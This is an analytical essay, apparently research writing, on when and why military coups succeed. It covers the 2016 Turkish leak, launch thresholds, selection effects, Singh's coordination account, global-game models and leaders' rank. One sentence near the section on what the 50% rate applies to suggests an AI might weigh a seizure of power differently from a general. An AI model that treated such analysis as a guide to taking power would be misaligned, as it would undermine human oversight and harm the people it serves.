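The two starting times are compatible because the plotters seized Akar inside the headquarters at 9 p.m. and people heard shots there at 10. The planned start is less certain, but 3 a.m. fits both the commandos' arrival in Marmaris and DW's report that the informer said Fidan would be kidnapped at that hour. A six-hour gap between the actual and planned starts is therefore reasonable.

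The evidence for why the coup started early is weaker. The reports that blame the leak rely mainly on unnamed officers and officials, some of whom had an interest in showing that the state had reacted well. Neither Fidan nor Akar testified in person to the parliamentary commission that investigated the coup. A writer in War on the Rocks argues that no account of the night stands up to rigorous analysis, and that about seven hours remain unexplained between the tip-off and 9:15 p.m., when plotters in Istanbul set up a WhatsApp group. Still, the leak probably did cause the early start, because the tip-off, the order to all units and the attack happened in that sequence, and the plotters created the group after the coup had begun, which suggests haste.

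It is harder to decide whether exposure caused the coup in Turkey to fail. The CDA Institute (2022), a Canadian defence research body, says the most important reason for the failure was that the plotters were forced to start early. A coder who agreed would list exposure as the cause.

DW's *Coup failure* points instead to the plotters' mistakes. They missed Erdoğan, underestimated the defences of the presidential palace and had not won over the police, which would make Turkey an execution error. They missed Erdoğan partly because of the leak, but better plotters might have kept a way to reach the commandos. The other two problems would have existed whatever time the coup began. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) stresses that the plotters acted outside the chain of command and so could not muster enough forces, which was a weakness in their position before they began.

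Esen and Gumuscu (2017) make the case for a strong defence. They credit the supporters whom Erdoğan's party brought into the streets with helping to keep the plotters away from strategic sites. The opposition parties also condemned the coup, which denied the plotters political and media support. But the size of the crowds may have depended on the leak, because it is much easier to fill the streets at 9 p.m. on a Friday than at 3 a.m.

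The Turkish plot leaked but is recorded as an attempt, so counting only conspiracies understates the damage leaks do. Without the leak, the plotters would probably have had a better chance, perhaps a much better one, but they would still have had to take the palace and win over the police.

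## Allowing for the plotters' choice of moment

The Turkish plotters of 2016 started early because they feared arrest, but most plotters probably have more control over the timing. They can wait until the ruler goes abroad, a friend commands the right garrison or protests weaken the government, and they can give up if no such moment comes. The 50% starting estimate is therefore a success rate for moments that plotters chose. The record doesn't show how often coups would succeed at other moments, because nobody attempted them then.

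### The launch threshold

Suppose that success would be worth G to a plotter and failure would cost him L, both compared with carrying on in his present job. If his chance of success is p, an attempt is worth p·G − (1 − p)·L to him on average. Doing nothing is worth zero. He therefore prefers to act when

p·G − (1 − p)·L ≥ 0

which rearranges to

p ≥ L/(G + L)

The right-hand side is the launch threshold, the lowest chance of success at which plotters would rather act than not. It depends only on the ratio of L to G. If failure would be as bad as success would be good, the threshold is 50%. If failure would be nine times as bad (L = 9G), the threshold is 90%. A plotter with three times as much to gain as to lose would act on a 25% chance.

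Nobody can measure G and L with any precision. Failed plotters risk prison, exile or death, and their families sometimes suffer too. Successful ones gain power and wealth, though they may soon lose both. Qi (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, uses the same inequality and proposes treating the two as roughly equal because both are large and hard to measure. That gives a threshold of 50%, close to the 49.9% success rate in Powell and Thyne's list. But two quantities that nobody can measure need not be equal, so the match is weak evidence. If every attempt had at least a 50% chance, the average should be above 50%, not slightly below it. Qi suggests that some plotters were irrational and others acted to save themselves.

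The formula also leaves out the possibility of a better opportunity later. An officer with a 55% chance today and good reason to expect 70% next month should wait, even though 55% is above his break-even point. Patient plotters will therefore sometimes act only when their chances are well above that point.

### When waiting is dangerous

Other plotters can't safely wait. When Idi Amin overthrew President Milton Obote of Uganda in 1971, Qi recounts, Obote was trying to remove him from his military command. A coup by people who expect the ruler to move against them first is called pre-emptive.

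Suppose that the ruler will purge the plotter with probability w if he does nothing, and that a purge would cost him as much as a failed coup. Doing nothing is now worth −w·L instead of zero, so he acts when

p·G − (1 − p)·L ≥ −w·L

and the threshold falls to

p ≥ L(1 − w)/(G + L)

With L = G and w = 0.6, the threshold is 20%, so a plotter can be right to launch a coup that will probably fail. The threshold approaches zero as w approaches 1. The Turkish plotters may have been close to that point once they expected arrest, so starting early may have been their best remaining option.

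Losing a command in a purge is usually less bad than failing in a coup. If D is the loss from a purge, the threshold is (L − w·D)/(G + L). In the same example, making a purge half as bad as a failed coup raises the threshold from 20% to 35%.

The risk of exposure also gives plotters a reason not to wait. At the illustrative rate of 0.5% per person per month, a plot known to 20 people has a 9.5% chance of being discovered each month. Suppose L = G, discovery is as bad as failure, and the plotters have a 50% chance of success today. Waiting a month is then worthwhile only if they expect their chance to rise above 55%.

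Civil wars provide some evidence that danger lowers the threshold. According to Sudduth (2020), in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, a coup attempt is about 82% more likely during a civil war than in peacetime. Bell and Sudduth (2015), in *The causes and outcomes of coup during civil war*, found that wartime attempts are also significantly less likely to succeed. They explain both findings by arguing that soldiers and senior officers suffer from the war and don't know what will become of the state, so they accept riskier attempts than in peacetime. The risk of a coup is much higher when the rebels are strong, which fits this explanation because officers on the losing side have the most to fear from waiting. War could also lower the success rate in other ways, such as by scattering the units that plotters need, but that alone wouldn't explain why attempts are more common.

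### Capozza's argument

If plotters act only when their chances pass some threshold, the success rate may reflect that threshold more than the strength of the governments they attack. Capozza (2026) takes this idea furthest in *When Coups Win*, where he writes that coups are "launched, not drawn", meaning that they are not a random sample of all the coups that might have happened. In his model, a small group of plotters moves as soon as its prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the observed success rate measures the plotters' ratio of risk to reward, not the strength of regimes.

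Capozza uses this to explain why the success rate is near one half and why it has hardly moved while attempts have become much rarer. Suppose officers in some country attempt a coup only when they have at least a 50% chance of success. They have a 50% chance in one month out of every 20 and a much lower chance in the others. The government then strengthens its guard, and they have a 50% chance in only one month out of every 60. Attempts fall by two-thirds, but half still succeed. Similarly, attempts in Powell and Thyne's list have fallen by about two-thirds since 2010, and about half still succeed.

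Qi's comparison of regimes shows the same pattern across countries. A country-year is one country observed for one year:

| Type of regime | Attempts per 100 country-years | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Military (a group of officers rules) | 17.2 | 48.2% |
| Personalist (one leader controls policy and the army) | 7.7 | 44.2% |
| Dominant party | 3.2 | 53.7% |
| Monarchy | 2.4 | 56.0% |
| Democracy | 2.3 | 51.6% |

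Officers attempt coups about seven times as often under military rule as in monarchies, but the success rates differ by no more than chance would produce. We would expect this if plotters everywhere waited for similar odds, but also if a coup, once launched, had a roughly even chance of success under any regime.

Capozza also claims that his argument explains why the plotters with the least firepower have the highest success rate. The threshold explains this only if lightly armed plotters have more to lose from failure, or less to gain from success, than other plotters. Weakness by itself would give them fewer chances worth taking, without changing how good a chance has to be for them to act.

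In his abstract, he presents these claims as results of a model and mentions no test against data, so for now they are a possible explanation of the pattern.

### Why the success rate can differ from the threshold

Taken literally, Capozza's argument implies that if half of coups succeed, the typical plotter wants power about as much as he fears failure, because L/(G + L) is one half only when L equals G. That is surprising for people who risk execution. But the success rate would also be 50% if failure were twice as bad as success was good and plotters who did nothing had a one in four chance of being purged. So even if plotters judge their chances accurately, we can't infer the ratio of L to G from the success rate unless we also know how dangerous it was to wait.

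Plotters also sometimes misjudge their chances, so the success rate in the record can differ from the chance they believed they had when they acted. If officers with a threshold of 60% regularly overestimate their chances by ten points, half of the attempts they make at that threshold succeed.

Plotters can make this mistake even if their estimates are right on average, because the moment that looks most promising is also the one when they are most likely to be overestimating their chances. Suppose that the true chance of success is 40% every month, and that the plotters' estimate each month is equally likely to be 30%, 40% or 50%. If they act only when their estimate reaches 50%, they will act in a month when they overestimate, and they will succeed only 40% of the time.

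Other plotters do better than their threshold because their chances can jump, for instance when a mass protest breaks out. If a plot's chances improve gradually, the plotters can act as soon as they reach the threshold, and the success rate will be close to it. But if the threshold is 30% and jumps leave plotters with chances spread evenly from 30% to 70%, attempts will succeed half the time on average. The success rate is higher than the threshold because it averages over all attempts, including those with much better chances than the minimum plotters will accept.

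This weakens Capozza's claim that the success rate is independent of regimes. The claim holds if plotters always act right at the threshold. If their chances jump past it, a stronger government could make the jumps smaller, and the average success rate would fall even though the threshold stayed the same.

### Telling selection from coincidence

The main alternative to selection is that the success rate is near one half for some unrelated reason, and that attempts declined because people lost interest in coups, which left the rate unchanged. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) fitted a model of coordination among potential participants to the Cline Center's data, with 839 country-years that had a coup and 376 that had a successful one. To make the estimation possible, they assumed that only the expected benefits of a coup determine whether anyone attempts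 it, and that the strength of the regime affects only whether the attempt succeeds.

The two approaches therefore make different predictions about the same changes:

| Change | If plotters act on a threshold | In the model of Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Governments become stronger | Fewer attempts, similar success rate | Same number of attempts, lower success rate |
| Power becomes less rewarding | Fewer attempts, higher success rate | Fewer attempts, similar success rate |

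Baker and colleagues used simulations to show how their assumption works. When they raised each country's democracy score by one standard deviation, which lowers the benefits of a coup in their estimates, the number of coups fell from 398 to about 370 and the success rate stayed at about 44%. When they made regimes weaker instead, the number of coups stayed at 398 but the success rate rose to 50%.

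Coup attempts have become less frequent, but their success rate has held steady. That could mean that governments became stronger and plotters kept to their threshold, or that coups became less attractive and the odds for those who still tried stayed the same. Baker and colleagues attribute the decline in attempts to lower benefits, but their model allows no other explanation. They acknowledge that fewer coups might also reflect stronger regimes or changes in information or in how people coordinate. Neither their results nor the steady success rate can therefore show whether Capozza is right.

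If plotters' choice of moment affects the success rate, attempts should succeed more often in countries that execute failed plotters than in countries that exile them, since plotters facing execution would insist on better odds. If the rate is near one half by coincidence, punishment should make little difference. Testing this would require better data on what happened to plotters after each failed attempt and on what punishment they could reasonably have expected beforehand.

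Army budgets offer a similar test. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* starts from the expectation that more resources make an army less willing to attempt a coup but better able to carry one out. Comfortable officers have more to lose, so if plotters act only when their chance of success passes some threshold, that threshold should be higher for these officers, and their attempts should succeed more often.

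Researchers could also compare attempts whose timing the plotters chose with attempts forced on them by a leak or an imminent purge. If selection matters, the forced attempts should fail more often. The civil war findings are the closest existing evidence, and they are consistent with selection. But whoever classifies the attempts would have to do so without knowing how they ended, because it is tempting to label failed attempts as forced.

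Selection also implies that a country's visible features should predict coup attempts better than they predict whether those attempts succeed, because plotters have already taken those features into account. Qi found roughly this. Regime type and economic performance predicted attempts. Most factors had no statistically significant effect on outcomes, although coups were less likely to succeed in richer countries. Baker and colleagues also found clearer effects on attempts than on outcomes, but they point out a simpler reason, which is that every country-year provides information about attempts, while only the few with a coup provide any about outcomes.

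Qi also estimated selection directly, by testing whether the unmeasured factors that made an attempt more likely also made it more likely to succeed. The estimated correlation was 0.709, positive as selection predicts, but its p-value was 0.445. An estimate at least that far from zero would appear about 45% of the time even if the true correlation were zero, so the data are compatible with either strong selection or none.

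The most direct evidence would be plotters' own estimates of their chances and the dates on which they nearly acted but decided not to. Such records exist mainly for failed plots, where investigators seized papers or questioned survivors, so they would over-represent plotters who misjudged their chances. Even so, a long series of postponements would show that a group was waiting for better odds.

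### What the 50% applies to

Plotters clearly have some choice of moment and strong reasons to use it, although nobody has measured how strong this selection is. The 50% estimate therefore applies to attempts by insiders who judged the moment worth the risk, not to attempts on a random date or in a randomly chosen country.

The gap could be very large. Suppose a group of officers would have a 50% chance of succeeding in one month out of 50 and a 5% chance in each of the others. If they act in a random month, their chance is (0.5 + 49 × 0.05)/50, or about 6%. If such groups always wait for the good month, the recorded success rate will be about 50%, even if their chance in the other months is zero.

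In Qi's table, 51.6% of coup attempts in democracies succeeded, but there were only 122 attempts in 5,303 country-years. Plotters presumably chose democracies and times that they thought gave them a chance, so the rate doesn't mean that officers in a typical democracy could take over the government half the time they tried.

50% is therefore probably an upper limit on the chance of success for someone who has to act on a date that others set, or who can't tell a good moment from a bad one. Someone more patient than past plotters could do better than 50% without being any better at carrying out a coup. An AI might also have a different threshold for acting than a general, since it would have different things to gain and lose.

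If plotters stopped making mistakes, they would have a better chance of success at any given moment. But if they kept the same threshold for acting, they would also start attempting coups they would previously have thought hopeless. There might then be many more attempts, with about half still succeeding, even though the plotters had become much better at seizing power.

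## How a coup is decided once it has begun

Once plotters make their first overt move, the outcome depends largely on officers in the rest of the armed forces who have not yet chosen a side. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how those officers choose in *Seizing Power* (2014). He listed every known military coup attempt between 1950 and 2000, then looked closely at seven in Ghana and at the Soviet coup of 1991. He compares three accounts of how plotters win, in which a coup resembles a battle, an election within the military, or a coordination game, where each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do.

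### Battles, elections and coordination games

The battle account comes mainly from Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) summarises it as the view that the stronger and more competent side wins, so speed, secrecy and tactical skill matter most. In its favour, a president whose guard has surrendered gains little from the sympathy of distant garrisons. The account can also explain why most coups kill few people. People rarely fight when they are sure to lose, so a coup may be bloodless simply because everyone could see which side was stronger.

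Singh objects that the two sides in a coup belong to the same country and hope to govern it afterwards. They are reluctant to use the force they would use against a foreign enemy, and the losing side usually surrenders or flees.

If a coup works like an election, officers back the side they agree with, and each side tries to win over the undecided. A government that its own officers despise will then find few defenders, however many tanks it has. Orbach quotes a historian of Nazi Germany who called the July 1944 attempt to overthrow Hitler the country's last election, in which only the generals voted and almost all of them chose Hitler.

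On the coordination account, which Singh prefers, officers join the side they expect to win, even if they dislike it, so the plotters' popularity does not decide whether they succeed. Plotters therefore try to convince officers that most of the army has already joined them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book *Seizing Power*.

Officers also need to know what other officers know. If ten garrison commanders each learn privately that the president has resigned, none of them can be sure the other nine have heard. If they all hear it in one broadcast, each knows that the others heard it and that they know he heard it. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Singh draws on Michael Chwe's book about it, *Rational Ritual*, according to a review in Good Authority, and uses the idea to explain why the two sides in a coup so often fight over broadcasting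 stations. He also argues that the content of the message matters. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, cites his example of Hugo Chávez's first attempt to take power in Venezuela, which had widespread support but failed, in Singh's view, because the plotters' message was garbled.

### What officers in Ghana told Singh

Singh used hundreds of hours of interviews to reconstruct the seven Ghanaian cases, from 1967 to 1981. According to Orbach, most of the officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They chose the likely winner, out of self-interest and because they felt responsible for their soldiers. They were unwilling to sacrifice their men to a lost cause or to start a firefight within their own army.

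The interviews provide evidence that a list of coups can't, but the officers were explaining, years later, a choice that could have ended their careers or their lives. "I could see who was going to win" is a safer reason to give for having joined a coup than "I wanted the government gone", and a less embarrassing reason for not having resisted one. The interviews may therefore understate how much the officers' political beliefs mattered.

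Ghana's 1967 coup attempt is hard to classify even though it is well documented. The plotters tried to overthrow the ruling National Liberation Council. Singh argues that they came close because they controlled the messages other officers received and created a "fog of coup" in which senior officers hesitated to oppose them. The attempt collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. Rabinowitz argues in The Strategy Bridge that loyalty outweighed coordination, and finds it odd that Singh counts the case as support for his argument. Confusion may well explain how the plotters got so far, but it doesn't explain why the officers who stopped them acted while the outcome was still in doubt.

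Rabinowitz also questions Singh's first case, from 1975, in which Ghana's military ruler, Ignatius Acheampong, removed mid-level officers and took more power for himself. By the definitions used here, that was a self-coup, so at most six of the seven Ghanaian cases were coup attempts. Orbach objects more broadly that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from one country. Singh's worldwide list also starts in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan. What Singh heard may reflect the Ghanaian army more than armies in general.

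Singh's worldwide statistical evidence consists mainly of two patterns. Coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, and so do coups in countries where earlier ones succeeded. He infers from the second pattern that officers judge a coup's chances by the outcomes of earlier ones. Rabinowitz doubts this, because a respected new leader can easily blame past failures on the incompetence of earlier plotters. The effect is unlikely to be very large. If past outcomes strongly affected later attempts, there would be more countries like Venezuela, where every recorded attempt failed, and some where nearly all succeed.

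### Two officers deciding whom to back

Singh builds his argument on a standard game called the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to do the same thing but disagree about what it should be. Suppose that a major and a colonel command the two garrisons that matter. The major prefers the government and the colonel prefers the plotters, but neither wants to end up fighting the other. With invented payoffs, their choices look like this:

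| | Colonel backs the plotters | Colonel backs the government |
|---|---|---|
| **Major backs the plotters** | Major 1, colonel 2 | 0 each |
| **Major backs the government** | 0 each | Major 2, colonel 1 |

Let p be the probability the major assigns to the colonel backing the plotters. Backing the plotters is worth p × 1 to the major, and backing the government is worth (1 − p) × 2, so he backs the plotters if p is at least two-thirds. The colonel backs them if he thinks there is at least a one-third chance that the major will.

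The coup succeeds if each officer is confident that the other will back the plotters, and fails if each is confident that the other will back the government. The major is disappointed in the first case and the colonel in the second, but the officers, their preferences and their weapons are the same in both.

The game also shows when preferences matter. Suppose that ending up on opposite sides costs each officer c instead of nothing, because their men would have to shoot at each other. The major's threshold becomes (2 + c)/(3 + 2c) and the colonel's (1 + c)/(3 + 2c):

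| Cost of a split (c) | Major needs to be this sure | Colonel needs to be this sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 56% | 44% |
| 18 | 51% | 49% |

When a split would be terrible, the two officers have almost the same threshold even though they want opposite things, and each does what he expects the other to do. This supports Singh's account for armies like Ghana's, whose officers dreaded fighting each other. If a split would do little harm, or one officer cares a great deal about who governs, the election account is more accurate. An officer who would rather fight than serve the plotters has no threshold, because he will resist them even if he is certain that everybody else has joined.

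### When nobody is sure how strong the government is

The game of the two officers has two stable outcomes and no way to predict which will happen. Economists deal with this by using a global game, in which each player has a slightly different private reading of the situation. Baker and colleagues base their model of coups on a global game.

In a model of a coup, each of a large number of officers chooses whether to join. The strength of the regime, θ (theta), is the share of officers who would have to join for the coup to succeed. A regime with θ = 0.6 falls if at least 60% of them join. A regime with θ of zero or less falls even if nobody joins, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everybody does. An officer gains b by joining a successful coup, loses 1 by joining a failed one, and gets 0 by staying out.

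If everybody knew θ exactly, any coup against a regime with θ between 0 and 1 could succeed or fail. In the global game, each officer's reading of θ is a little too high or too low, and he knows that the others' readings differ from his. He joins if his reading is below some cutoff. When the errors are small enough, only one cutoff is consistent with everybody's reasoning, and we can find it by considering an officer whose reading is exactly at it.

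That officer is undecided, so he must put the chance of success exactly at his launch threshold, L/(G + L), which is 1/(1 + b) when the gain is b and the loss is 1.

The officer also knows that the people who join will be those with lower readings than his. When the errors are tiny, he can't tell whether his own reading is among the highest or the lowest. From where he stands, the share of officers with lower readings is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The coup succeeds if that share is at least θ, which has a probability of 1 − θ. Setting 1 − θ equal to 1/(1 + b) gives the critical strength

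θ* = b/(1 + b)

Regimes weaker than θ* fall, and stronger ones survive. If the gain from joining a successful coup equals the loss from joining a failed one, b is 1 and θ* is 0.5. If the gain is three times the loss, b is 3 and θ* is 0.75. A regime with a strength of 0.6 therefore survives in the first case, because nobody joins the coup, and falls in the second, because everybody does.

With b = 1, a regime with a strength of 0.6 survives even though all the officers would have gained by joining together. This miscoordination happens without any mistake by the plotters. Better planning would have prevented it only if it changed what the officers expected of one another or what they stood to gain.

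The global game leaves out attempts to manipulate officers' beliefs, which are central to Singh's account. Officers in the game can misjudge the regime's strength, but nobody tries to mislead them. In the limiting case, a regime's survival depends only on its strength and on b, so a broadcast that "makes a fact" has no effect.

### What the coup data add

Baker and colleagues used their 839 country-years with a coup to estimate, among other things, how noisy the officers' readings were. They needed to know how many people joined each coup, which hardly any dataset records, so they used labels already in the data. They assumed that "conspiratorial" coups were weak, with fewer than 10% of potential participants joining, and that "popular" coups were strong, with more than 90% joining.

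| Attack | Failed | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 198 | 0 | 0% |
| Neither | 254 | 305 | 54.6% |
| Strong | 11 | 71 | 86.6% |
| All | 463 | 376 | 44.8% |

The zero in the first row almost certainly results from the Cline Center's definition of a conspiracy and is not evidence that participation decides coups. In the edition of the data that the paper used, a conspiracy is a plot "thwarted prior to execution", so it was never launched and could not have succeeded.

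The "weak" labels seem to come from the Cline Center's conspiracy category. The paper attributes them to Powell and Thyne's data in one place and to its own dataset in another, but its 198 "weak" country-years are close to the 205 conspiracies, among 1,000 events, that the Cline Center reports for the next edition of its data.

The "strong" label has a similar problem. The Wikipedia editor SamuelRiv copied the definitions from an earlier edition of the Cline Center's codebook into *List of coups and coup attempts*. An event counts as a popular revolt if a large rebellion overthrows the leader or forces him to resign, or if members of the elite remove him to appease the public. Success is therefore nearly part of the definition, which probably inflates the 87% success rate, although the coders can't have applied the definition strictly, since 11 of the 82 strong attacks failed. Whether an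 event is a popular revolt also depends on how many civilians took to the streets, which is weak evidence of how many officers changed sides.

Without those two groups, 559 country-years remain, with a success rate of 54.6% and no comparison group. Removing only the conspiracies leaves 641 country-years, of which 376, or 59%, had a successful coup. The 44.8% in the table is low mainly because it includes conspiracies. The 59% is higher than the Cline Center's 53.6% partly because a year with one failure and one success counts as a success.

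The labels also affect the rest of the model. Baker and colleagues estimate the noise in officers' readings from the exceptions it produces, which are weak coups that succeeded and strong ones that failed. Because the labels make weak successes impossible by definition, the estimate rests on the few strong failures and on how many coups carry each label. Baker and colleagues also use the model to ask what would have happened if potential participants had had more reliable information. Among the 398 coups in that exercise, strong failures drop from three to about one, and the number of successes hardly changes, from 173 to 173.4. Because this result depends on the labels, it is poor evidence that better information would leave the number of successes almost unchanged. That may still be true, since better information helps officers recognise a strong regime as well as a weak one.

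### How many failures might be miscoordination

Baker and colleagues do not calculate how many coups fail through miscoordination, but we can estimate it from the simplest version of the model, which doesn't use the labels. In that version, regimes facing a coup have an average strength of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 1. Out of 100 coups, about 45 succeed. About 27 fail against regimes with a strength above 1, which would have survived even if everybody had joined. The other 28 fail against regimes that would have fallen if enough officers had joined. By this estimate, about half of all failures are due to miscoordination and half to defender strength.

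The plots also distort this, because the model counts them as launched coups that failed. Refitting the averages to the 641 country-years without plots gives about 59 successes, 24 cases of miscoordination and 17 regimes too strong to topple.

The split also depends heavily on the standard deviation of 1, which Baker and colleagues assumed. They describe it as a convention that fixes the scale. But the scale is already fixed, because the share of officers who join must lie between 0 and 1, so changing the standard deviation changes the answer:

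| Standard deviation of regime strength | Share of failures due to miscoordination |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% |
| 1 (their assumption) | 51% |
| 2 | 26% |

All three versions produce the same overall success rate, so a list of successes and failures can't show how often coups failed because officers who could have won by acting together did not. Finding that out requires studying the failures one at a time.

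### Violence and success

Chin's figures in allAfrica seem to count against the view that coups are battles. Coups succeed 85% of the time when nobody threatens force, but less than 40% of the time when they lead to more than 1,000 deaths. If coups were battles, we might expect the side more willing to fight to do better.

Violence could cause a coup to fail in several ways. Officers who might have accepted a new president may turn against plotters who have killed their comrades. A long fight also gives the government time to bring in loyal units and shows everyone that the outcome is still undecided.

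But violence may also be a symptom of divided security forces. Chin explains that coups without threats usually happen because the security forces remain united under a senior command. A united army makes success likely and leaves nobody to fight, so it would produce the 85% success rate even if violence had no effect. In coups that kill more than 1,000 people, both sides kept fighting, so the plotters had already failed to win quickly.

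A made-up example shows how large a gap this can create. Suppose violence never changes an outcome. In 50 attempts the army hardly resists, so 85% succeed and 10% turn violent. In another 50 most of the army resists, so 15% succeed and 80% turn violent. Overall, 72% of the peaceful attempts and 23% of the violent ones succeed. The gap is as wide as the one in Chin's data, and all of it comes from the army's attitude at the start.

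The 85% may also be too high, because lists of coups leave out failed attempts more often than successes. Attempts in which generals quietly press a president to resign, then give up when he refuses, are especially easy to miss.

A fairer test would be whether, among attempts that began with similar support in the army, those in which the plotters fired first failed more often. Even that would be imperfect, because plotters who expect resistance are more likely to plan for violence. The figures show that peaceful coups are likely to succeed, but they are weak evidence that plotters could improve their odds by using less violence.

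If nearly 40% of coups with over 1,000 deaths succeed, plotters sometimes win by force even after persuasion has plainly failed.

### Whether belief follows strength

Officers who want to back the winner have to guess who that will be, and the obvious way is to see who has more troops. If they do, their beliefs mostly follow real strength. The coordination account then describes how the stronger side wins, so it no longer competes with the battle account. Sutton raises a similar objection about rank. Generals may succeed more often because they command more firepower, regardless of what their rank leads others to expect.

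To separate the two accounts, we need cases in which the weaker side won because officers thought it would. Singh's best example is the Soviet coup of 1991, whose leaders lost despite having much more power than their opponents. Such cases show that the weaker side can win this way, but a few chosen examples can't show how often it does.

Rabinowitz suggests in The Strategy Bridge that plotters can make a convincing case only if soldiers already see the government as illegitimate. She points to several failed coups in the early years of Jerry Rawlings's junta in Ghana, which Singh does not examine, and argues that they may have failed because Rawlings was popular.

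The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is a problem for Singh's emphasis on broadcasting. The plotters took over the state broadcaster and the studios of CNN Türk, and still lost. Orbach argues that no single broadcast can decide a coup in a country with many television channels and social media, particularly when the president can address the nation by phone, as Erdoğan did. This is a good objection to the idea that control of the airwaves decides a coup. It is a weaker objection to the coordination account itself, because officers who could see the president free and giving orders had good reason to doubt that the plotters had won.

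Orbach's strongest evidence that ideology matters comes from Japan. On 26 February 1936, lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, assassinated political and military leaders and occupied much of the area. In the first hours, the army's leadership was split, the coup's supporters were better placed than its opponents, and some undecided officers began to think the coup would succeed. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put down the revolt, and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against the rebels himself if the generals did not act. The coup ended within days, and it lasted that long only because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

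A defender of Singh could say that the emperor's order worked like a broadcast, letting every officer know at once which side the others would take, but it had that effect only because the officers believed the emperor was divine and each knew that the others believed it too. In the two-officer game, this belief raises the major's threshold, perhaps so high that nothing the plotters say can reach it. Orbach makes a similar point about Germany in 1944, where both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive. The coordination account can explain both cases only if we know in advance what the officers believed, but Singh claimed that their beliefs hardly matter.

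Some coups end before most officers have to choose a side, as in Benin in 2025 and apparently in Niamey in 2026. A guard whose own future depends on the ruler has little reason to wait and see who wins.

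## Weighing the leaders' rank against the quality of their plan

In 1969 Muammar al-Gaddafi, a little-known army captain, and other low-ranking officers overthrew the king of Libya. That year the three chiefs of staff of Brazil's armed forces also removed their ailing president, Artur da Costa e Silva. Eschenauer-Engler (2023), in *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises*, points out that most studies would treat both successful coups as the same kind of event. But the Brazilians already commanded the forces that might have stopped them, while the Libyans had to get past officers who outranked them. Better planning could turn many failed coups into successes if the outcome usually depends on the plan, but it would turn few if the outcome usually depends on the plotters' position.

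### Luttwak's case for planning

Luttwak treats a coup as a technical operation that the more competent side is likely to win. This is a strong argument, because the government has more soldiers than the plotters at the start of almost any coup, yet about half of coups succeed. Skill could explain this. The plotters know what is happening from the first minute and the government doesn't, so a competent attempt may be over before the government has used its larger force.

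Planning can make up for low rank. Colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser led the Egyptian coup of 1952, with General Muhammad Naguib taking part. If junior plotters can recruit a general, their position depends partly on their plan.

Luttwak still thought position mattered. *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (Anderson, 2016) quotes him doubting that science can account for the ambitions of "a few strategically well placed individuals". A plan has to achieve less when its leaders are better placed.

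### Success rates by rank

Singh finds that a coup attempt's chance of success rises with its leader's rank. He sorts attempts by the level of the army they came from. Generals usually lead attempts from the top, and majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels lead those from the middle. Captains, more junior officers and enlisted men lead those from the bottom. Of his 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, 156 came from the top and 197 from the middle or the bottom. The other 118 have no level because he could not identify the leaders or they came from several levels.

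In their study of the Middle East and North Africa, Albrecht and Eibl (2018) use two groups instead of three, elite officers and lower-ranking combat officers. They argue that the two have different incentives, opportunities and capacities. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) applies a similar division to 477 coup attempts worldwide. Its elite officers are political insiders, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff and members of ruling juntas. Everyone else counts as a combat officer, including a general with no share in political power.

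*Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) lists 474 coups, including some led by civilians, and classifies military leaders by rank. It counts colonels and lieutenant colonels as senior officers only in armies that have no generals.

| List | Leaders | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albrecht and colleagues, 1950–2017 | Elite officers | 191 | 76% |
| | Combat officers | 286 | 29% |
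| Eschenauer-Engler, 1950–2020 | Senior officers | 206 | about 59–70% |
| | Mid-ranking and junior officers | 211 | 36% |
| | Civilians | 35 | about 50% |

The success rate of 59% to 70% for senior officers is an estimate. The list takes its outcomes from Powell and Thyne, so about half of its 474 coups succeeded. Subtracting the other groups' successes leaves those of senior officers. The high figure assumes that none of the 22 coups with unidentified leaders succeeded, and the low figure assumes that all of them did.

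The 47-point gap between elite and combat officers is far too large to be chance. Its margin of sampling error is about eight points either way. It may also explain why some regions have slightly higher success rates than others. If elite officers succeeded 76% of the time everywhere and combat officers 29%, the mix of leaders alone would predict the following rates:

| Region | Share led by elite officers | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
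|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 34% | 45% | 46% |
| Americas | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 38% | 47% | 47% |
| Asia | 55% | 55% | 56% |
| Europe | 40% | 48% | 27% |

The prediction is far off only for Europe, which had just 15 attempts. Some of the close agreement elsewhere must be luck, because with samples this small we would expect errors of several percentage points even if the leaders were the only difference between regions. Still, Asia's higher success rate is probably due in part to its larger share of coups by insiders.

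### Where the lists disagree

The two lists often put the same coup in different groups. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre classify 51 of the combat officer coups as coups by senior officers, and 22 of the elite officer coups as coups by mid-ranking or junior officers. A coup's classification can depend heavily on the rules used. In Mauritania, for example, colonels and lieutenant colonels led all six coups between 1978 and 2005, but colonel was the army's highest rank for many of those years. A list that went by formal rank alone would treat these leaders as mid-ranking.

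Nasser's second coup, in 1954, shows why Albrecht and colleagues prefer political position to military rank when classifying coup leaders. Nasser was still a colonel when he pushed Naguib aside, but they count him as an elite officer because he was a member of the ruling junta.

The gap in success rates is 23 to 34 percentage points when researchers classify coup leaders by rank and 47 when they classify them by political position. We would expect this if a general outside the ruling group gained less from his rank than one inside it.

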